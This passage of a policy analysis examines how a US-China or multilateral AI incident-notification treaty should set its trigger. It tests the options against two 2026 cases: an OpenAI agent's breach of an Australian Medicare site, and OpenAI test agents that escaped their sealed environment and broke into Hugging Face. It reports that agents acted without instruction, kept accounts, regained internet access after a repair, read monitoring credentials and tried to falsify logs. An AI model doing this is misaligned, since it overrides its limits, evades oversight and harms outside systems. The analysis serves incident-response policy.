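| Recipient | The other government; no named office |

Bessent also describes no obligation. Each state *can* alert the other, so the channel is not yet a duty to notify. It covers a country's own models, whereas the IHR look at where the event takes place. The nuclear convention is closer, since it covers the facilities of a state and of companies under its jurisdiction, including reactors wherever they are. Basing the channel on whose model it is works well when only the developer runs the model, but badly when anyone can download the weights. If a company in a third country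 alters a Chinese model and loses control of it, Beijing may not know, and the third country is not part of the arrangement.

On 17 November, a week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public materials did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. China's public summary of the September agreement omitted several topics Bessent expected to discuss, including tests of advanced models before release.

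Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, which Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI to prevent safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet released its own account. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

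Most recently, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained this. An oral understanding between two presidents may have some value, but an official on night duty cannot look it up when deciding whether to report a strange event at a laboratory to the other government. None of these accounts of Shenzhen gives a threshold for using the incident channel.

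Specialists expect different thresholds for when the United States and China should notify each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments first need domestic systems that make their major companies report serious incidents, and must then agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that enters a Chinese database and leaves without damaging it would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. If the United States used Chan's threshold and China used Triolo's, Chinese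 officials could suspect the United States of concealing an incident that it simply didn't consider reportable.

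## Applying a "may" trigger to ambiguous AI events

Two AI incidents in 2026 can be used to test a "may" trigger. In June an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally entered an Australian government website. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No treaty required anyone to warn another state about either incident, but the records are detailed enough to work out when notice would have been due under different rules.

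### What makes an AI event ambiguous

Even the company responsible for an AI event may not know that it is the source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a campaign by autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model powered them. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download. Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether OpenAI was among the victims. The Swedes made the opposite mistake in 1986, when they searched their own power station for the source of fallout from Chernobyl.

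A test can also reach real systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published in August 2026, the agents were being tested on how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on a sealed environment to keep them off the internet. Staff expect to see attacks in such a test. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests.

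It is often unclear which state's territory an AI event occurred in. The commands that opened the Australian website came from an American company's agent but ran on an Australian government server. If a rule required a state to notify only events in its own territory, as Article 6 of the IHR does, the duty could have fallen on Australia, which knew nothing about the event.

Copies of a model may still be running after the developer believes it has ended an incident. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had created a permanent account on one of its servers. It took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Axios reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. VOA, citing Reuters, writes that they tried to falsify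 logs. A developer in that position cannot be sure its records are complete. If a model's weights leave the developer's network, anyone who has them can run copies that the developer cannot count.

Finally, a developer may discover that a model has a dangerous ability before the model has used it. The possible harm can be very large, but there is no victim, no intrusion and perhaps nothing that counts as an event.

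### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs a public website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs a breach of that site from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), it failed to get non-public data from another health agency, turned to the Medicare site, and found a way to read both public and non-public files.

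OpenAI discovered this weeks later, when it reviewed billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The review had found no evidence that the model had read patient records or kept any access.

The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes a minister admitting that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They saw the message after almost 36 hours. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact, and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce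 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach.

About 83 days passed between the breach and the email. The press reported 84 because it mixed a Californian date with an Australian one. Nobody seems to have known about the breach for roughly 54 of those days, but the company knew for at least 29.

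Suppose the United States had owed Australia a notice within 24 hours, and that anything a developer knows counts as known to its government. Suppose also that serious harm means deaths, injuries, major disruption of an essential service, or large-scale loss of private data.

| Trigger | Deadline if the clock starts at awareness | Deadline if it starts at a completed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm has happened | None | None |
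| Serious harm is likely | None | None |
| Serious harm may happen | 13 August at the latest | A day after OpenAI finished, so the email of 10 September could have been on time |

The argument that the event met the "may" trigger in August rests more on the weakness the agent had used than on what the agent had done. Anybody else could have found the same way in, and the site stayed open until 15 September. Only Services Australia could check whether an intruder could get from the statistics site to anything more sensitive, so OpenAI could not rule that out.

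Severity made more difference here than probability. If a rule treated unauthorised entry into a government computer as harm in itself, all three triggers would have been met on 12 August, with no need to argue about "may". An earlier notice would not have prevented any known damage, although nobody could have known that at the time.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded under questioning in Australia's parliamentary inquiry that the company should have contacted officials directly. He said it had treated the event as a technical matter, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report that cites the Guardian. Australia then took more than five days to close the site, even though it had the email.

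### Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw three signs of trouble before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The second sign was the alert of 27 June. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a server that supplied them with software, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weakness, reported it to the software's maker on 6 July, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

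Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the break-in, and OpenAI realised its own agents were the intruders. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

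The same 24-hour deadline gives the following dates. They are based on the assumptions that the damage was serious and that Hugging Face is a foreign company, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes it as American. If it counts as American here, the break-in crossed no border unless foreign customers lost data, which Hugging Face was still checking on 16 July.

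| Trigger | Deadline if the clock starts at awareness | Deadline if it starts at a completed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm has happened | 21 July | 21 July, or late August if the full investigation counts as the assessment |
| Serious harm is likely | 20 or 21 July | 21 July |
| Serious harm may happen | 6 July; on a stricter reading, 28 June or late May | None for the early signs if staff judged them harmless, then 21 July |

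OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, which would have met every deadline except those that run from awareness of an event that "may" cause harm. On 5 July its staff knew that agents in a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off, had controlled the server between them and the internet. That seems enough to meet a "may" trigger. The alert of 27 June is a weaker case, because responders had seen agents probing an internal network but had no evidence of harm outside it. These judgements are made with hindsight, as is OpenAI's admission that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

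It is less clear what a notice on 6 July would have achieved. Nobody knew which company the agents would attack, so the notice could only have warned that agents had escaped their test environment and might do so again. A hosting company could have watched for unusual automated activity and perhaps cancelled publicly exposed user credentials, like those the agents used. The larger benefit might have been inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incident response did not then understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Someone who had to sign a warning to a foreign government would probably have asked more questions before the tests resumed.

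### The four questions, adapted

An AI version of the test could keep the structure of Annex 2, with four questions and a duty to notify after two "yes" answers.

| Question | Grounds for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the harm, or the potential harm, serious? | Deaths, injuries, disruption of an essential service or large-scale loss of private data; access that could lead to any of these; a need for outside help |
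| 2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Unknown model or unknown route; actions that nobody instructed; failure of a control that staff had trusted; return of a behaviour after a repair |
| 3. Is there a significant risk that the event has reached or will reach another state? | Entry into a foreign system; accounts, programs or weights outside the developer's control; use of the same flawed model abroad |
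| 4. Is there a significant risk that another state will retaliate or impose restrictions? | A government, military or essential service as the target; an event that looks like a deliberate attack; bans after similar events |

The fourth question changes most. The original concerns limits on travel and trade, and the AI version adds retaliation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that a government that distrusts another could easily mistake a technical failure for hostile action, with little time or information to tell the difference. Early notice is most useful when the risk of such a mistake is greatest.

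One of the three cases below is invented. In it, a developer tests a new model on a sealed simulation of a power company's network. The model takes control in three of ten attempts, though staff had expected none to succeed. The model has not been released and has affected nothing outside the simulation. As with the pneumonia cluster, a cautious assessor and a relaxed one look at the same facts.

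| Question | Medicare site, on 12 August | OpenAI's network, on 5 July | Simulated power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious? | Split. The agent seems to have read no patient records, but the way in is still open. | Split. The only loss is an outage at OpenAI, but the agents had a route to the internet. | Split. Nothing has happened, but a real attack could be grave. |
| 2. Unusual? | Both yes. Nobody told the agent to break in. | Split. The test is about breaking in, but not into this server. | Split. The result is above the forecast, but models keep improving. |
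| 3. Another state? | Both yes. The server is Australian. | Split. Agents reached the internet, but staff have closed the route. | Both no. The model is still in the laboratory. |
| 4. Retaliation or restrictions? | Split. The target is a government, but a minor site. | Both no. No foreign system is known to be affected. | Split. A rival might react to news of the ability, if it leaked. |
| Result | Both notify | Only the cautious one notifies | Only the cautious one notifies |

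The Medicare case clearly meets this test, even though Australia rated it "low". Yes answers to the questions about unusual behaviour and the border are enough, without any finding of serious harm. This could make the test too broad, since an agent that bypassed a blocked page on a foreign newspaper's website would qualify on the same two answers.

The second question, whether an event is unexpected, also becomes harder to answer "yes" as incidents multiply. By 12 August OpenAI had already dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, so a lenient assessor could have decided that another escape was no longer unexpected. The event would then have had only one "yes", and no notice would have been sent. Focal points had the same problem with the resistant *Klebsiella* bacteria. The instructions for question 2 could address this by counting any failure of a control as unexpected, however many there have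 been.

For 5 July, the assessors disagree mainly about whether the repair had worked. If it had, the agents were back inside their test and the relaxed answers to questions 1 and 3 are reasonable; otherwise, the cautious answers are. Agents were on the public internet three days later, but an engineer could honestly have believed on 5 July that the repair had worked. An assessor therefore needs to ask what would happen if the repair failed, which is how Annex 2 uses the word "potential".

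Disagreement over the simulation is the least useful, because more facts would not settle it. The assessors know exactly what the model did but disagree about whether an ability is an event at all. Training such a model is arguably an event, by analogy with the IHR definition, which covers occurrences that create a *potential* for disease. But the ability does not begin or end on a particular day, and other developers may be close to having it too. Regular exchanges between governments suit it better than an emergency notice, unless the developer is about to release the model or has lost control of it.

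### Published designs

The most developed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel through which civilian agencies of the two countries would share urgent technical facts. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually performs worse. Officials would follow a three-tier framework for when and how to use the channel, but the preview of the research does not describe the tiers.

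"Endangers" makes this a kind of "may" trigger, since nobody needs to have been hurt, but the severity threshold is very high. The Medicare breach needed only a small technical team, so it would not qualify. OpenAI's discovery of 5 July almost certainly would not either. The break-in at Hugging Face might, depending on how large a "large-scale" response has to be. As in the 1971 agreement on nuclear incidents, limiting the duty to grave harms keeps the number of notifications small. But an assessor can rarely tell on the first day whether an AI event will need a large-scale response, so many warnings would come after the assessment, when they are less useful.

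Elmgren and Koh also want to keep out of the channel clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state, along with disputes about who was responsible. Their rule excludes only "clearly adversarial" incidents, so an event of unknown origin can still go through. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have said whether a state, a criminal or an accident was behind the break-in, and a rule that admitted only proven accidents would have excluded the break-in.

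Elmgren and Koh argue for a separate channel because the existing ones have a poor record. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh therefore want officials to use the AI channel regularly for minor matters, so that a call during a crisis is not the first. They suggest that the State Department run the American end, supported by the government's AI testing centre, and that the foreign ministry run the Chinese end, with the Cyberspace Administration as its technical partner or in the lead.

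Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (also from IAPS), propose a wider standing forum that would draw up shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures, and review incidents. They model it on the two militaries' regular talks about encounters at sea, and include military AI, which the narrower channel leaves to others. The narrower channel is quicker to set up, but the forum would do more to reduce the split answers in the table above, because officials who had reviewed the events of 5 July together would find it easier to agree on what counts as a failed control. Neither design obliges a state to send a warning, although the forum could later agree on procedures that do.

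Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, would start smaller, with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. But his list of subjects is broader than Elmgren and Koh's definition, and includes unexpected behaviour by leading models, significant cyber events involving AI, and weaknesses in AI systems. If it were used as a trigger, the list would probably have covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI's discovery of 5 July. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that warnings should reach both countries' leaders quickly if an incident involves the systems that control nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure. Such incidents would be a reasonable top tier for any of these designs.

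### Objections and replies

*Tests produce too many anomalies.* OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and agents under test often behave strangely. A duty to notify every anomaly would overwhelm the recipient, as over-reporting by banks suggests. But most anomalies never leave the test, and a rule can ignore those. Failures inside the developer's own network, like the one on 5 July, are harder. Excluding them would lose the only warning that could have come before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody outside the companies can say how many notices would result from including them. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and published six reports. That suggests a manageable number, though companies choose what they publish.

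A notice might reveal a weakness that others could exploit, a victim's private data, or what an unreleased model can do. A short first notice avoids much of this, because it has to say which systems may be affected and what the recipient should check, but not how the agent got in. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was roughly like this and offered supporting evidence separately. Recipients may want secrecy as much as senders do. Information Age reports that Australian officials worried OpenAI would publish before the government was ready, and that the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to agree not to.

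The reply fails when the ability itself is the secret. In the case of the simulated power company, a notice would reveal only that the model can attack power networks. Governments that compete over AI are unlikely to share that information in an emergency message, which is another reason to leave test results to slower talks. Paul Triolo, the consultant who expects unauthorised access to be the trigger, told VOA that whether a channel between the United States and China lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

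*The recipient may mistake a warning for an attack or an excuse.* Silence does not prevent this, because a victim that detects an intrusion will suspect an attacker. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and had already reported the matter to the police. Four days later its explanation had changed because OpenAI had contacted it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and the source had stayed silent, those four days could have been dangerous.

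A harder version of the objection is that a state could attack deliberately and then report an accident, and a notice cannot rule this out. The sender can make its account more believable by stopping the agents, handing over logs and helping with repairs, which a real attacker would not want to do. The recipient would still have to decide whether to trust logs that the sender controls and the agents may have altered.

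Companies and states may see a notice as an admission. Companies fear lawsuits and prosecution, and states fear that a warning will count as accepting responsibility. Australia's response to the Medicare breach offers some evidence of the consequences of staying silent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* records that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack itself minor, but said that OpenAI took "way too long" to report it and that the manner of the notice was "unacceptable". On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, which include reporting duties and possible criminal penalties for serious failures. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics.

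Press accounts differ on how firm Australia's reporting duty is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review recommends that officials consider such a duty, but sets neither a rule nor a start date. The anger at OpenAI was about both the intrusion and the delay in reporting it, so the case cannot show how Australia would have treated a prompt notice.

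### A sample clause

The following text combines the choices that the two cases support. It is written for a treaty between any number of states.

> Each Party shall notify the contact points of the other Parties of any AI event that may cause serious harm outside its territory, if the event occurs in its territory or involves a model whose developer is under its jurisdiction. An AI event is an unauthorised action by an AI system, a failure of the controls on an AI system, or the loss or theft of a model's weights. A test result with no effect outside the test is not an event. An event meets the "may cause serious harm" test if an AI system has entered a computer system of a government or essential service in another State without permission, if the weights of a model on the agreed list have left the developer's control, or if the answer to at least two questions in the Annex is "yes". The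 Party shall notify within 48 hours after the developer, the operator or a public authority becomes aware of the event, whether or not the cause is known. The first notice may be incomplete. The Party shall send an update every seven days until it closes the event. Recipients shall keep the notice confidential, except as necessary to protect people and systems. A notice is not an admission of fault or responsibility.

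A weaker text than "shall notify" would say "should" or "may", as in the voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh propose. The United States and China would accept that sooner, and it might build the habit of calling. But OpenAI was free to warn Australia in August and did not do so for at least 29 days. States could also begin with "should" and agree on a date to review the word.

Notices go to "the contact points of the other Parties." Notifying only the affected state would keep more information secret, but on 5 July nobody could have identified an affected state. A central body like the World Health Organization could sort the notices and hide the sender's identity at first, but no such body exists for AI. The contact points must be offices staffed at night and on weekends, since using a general inbox delayed Australia by a day and a half.

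If the trigger were "is likely to cause serious harm" instead of "may cause serious harm", neither case would have produced a notice before 19 July. Replacing "serious harm" with "harm" would require notices for a great many trivial intrusions. The stricter alternative, harm that needs an urgent large-scale response, suits a communication line to national leaders better than one between technical offices.

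The words **"occurs in its territory or involves a model whose developer is under its jurisdiction"** base the duty on both territory and the developer. A rule based only on territory could have left Australia with the duty in the Medicare case. A rule based only on the developer fails for altered copies of a model that anyone can download. Using both will sometimes produce two notices about one event, which is a minor drawback.

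The words "a failure of the controls on one" cover the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July. Without them, the clause would start with the first unauthorised action that somebody noticed outside the company. The clause could exclude fewer test results, for example by requiring a notice when a developer decides to release a model with a listed dangerous ability. That would give other states time to prepare but would also expose commercial plans.

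**"Has entered a computer system of a government or essential service."** The two listed events are treated like smallpox in Annex 2, so they are notifiable without applying the questions. The Medicare breach would fall under this clause. Without a list, every case would depend on the questions. The list is short because a longer one would soon be out of date, and the Annex questions cover other events.

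The test requires a notice when the answer to at least two questions is yes. Requiring three would cut the patterns of answers that lead to a notice from eleven to five, and the relaxed assessor of the Medicare breach would not have sent one without the list. Requiring only one would raise the number of patterns to fifteen and cover many trivial events.

The clause requires notice **"within 48 hours after the developer, the operator or a public authority becomes aware."** This allows about a day for the company to tell its government and a day for the government to pass the notice on. Notice would have been due by 14 August in the Medicare case and by 7 July, the day the tests resumed, for the server takeover. Starting the clock with the government's own knowledge would be fairer to officials, but a company could then delay the notice by staying silent. The clause therefore needs national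 laws that make developers report at once, and the United States has no such federal law. A stricter version would also start the clock when the developer *should* have known. In the Medicare case that might have been June, but the rule would punish a company for not finding one run among billions.

The words **"whether or not its cause is known"** prevent a state from waiting to notify until it finds the cause. If it could wait, the notice about Hugging Face would have been due only after 20 July. The Straits Times reports that Kwon told the Australian inquiry OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The weekly update then supplies what the first notice lacked. A shorter interval would suit an event that is still spreading, but small offices would spend their time writing updates instead of investigating.

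The phrase "except as necessary to protect people and systems" allows limited disclosure. Complete secrecy would protect the sender best, but Services Australia could not have shut its website without telling some staff why. Immediate publication would tell criminals that a weakness exists before anyone has repaired it.

**"Not an admission of fault or responsibility."** A stronger clause would protect timely notifiers from penalties, as Australia is considering. That would give companies more reason to report, but a careless developer could escape punishment by reporting promptly. The protection could cover late discovery of an event but not the carelessness that caused it. Neither version prevents a government from drawing its own conclusions about a state whose agents are repeatedly found in its computers.
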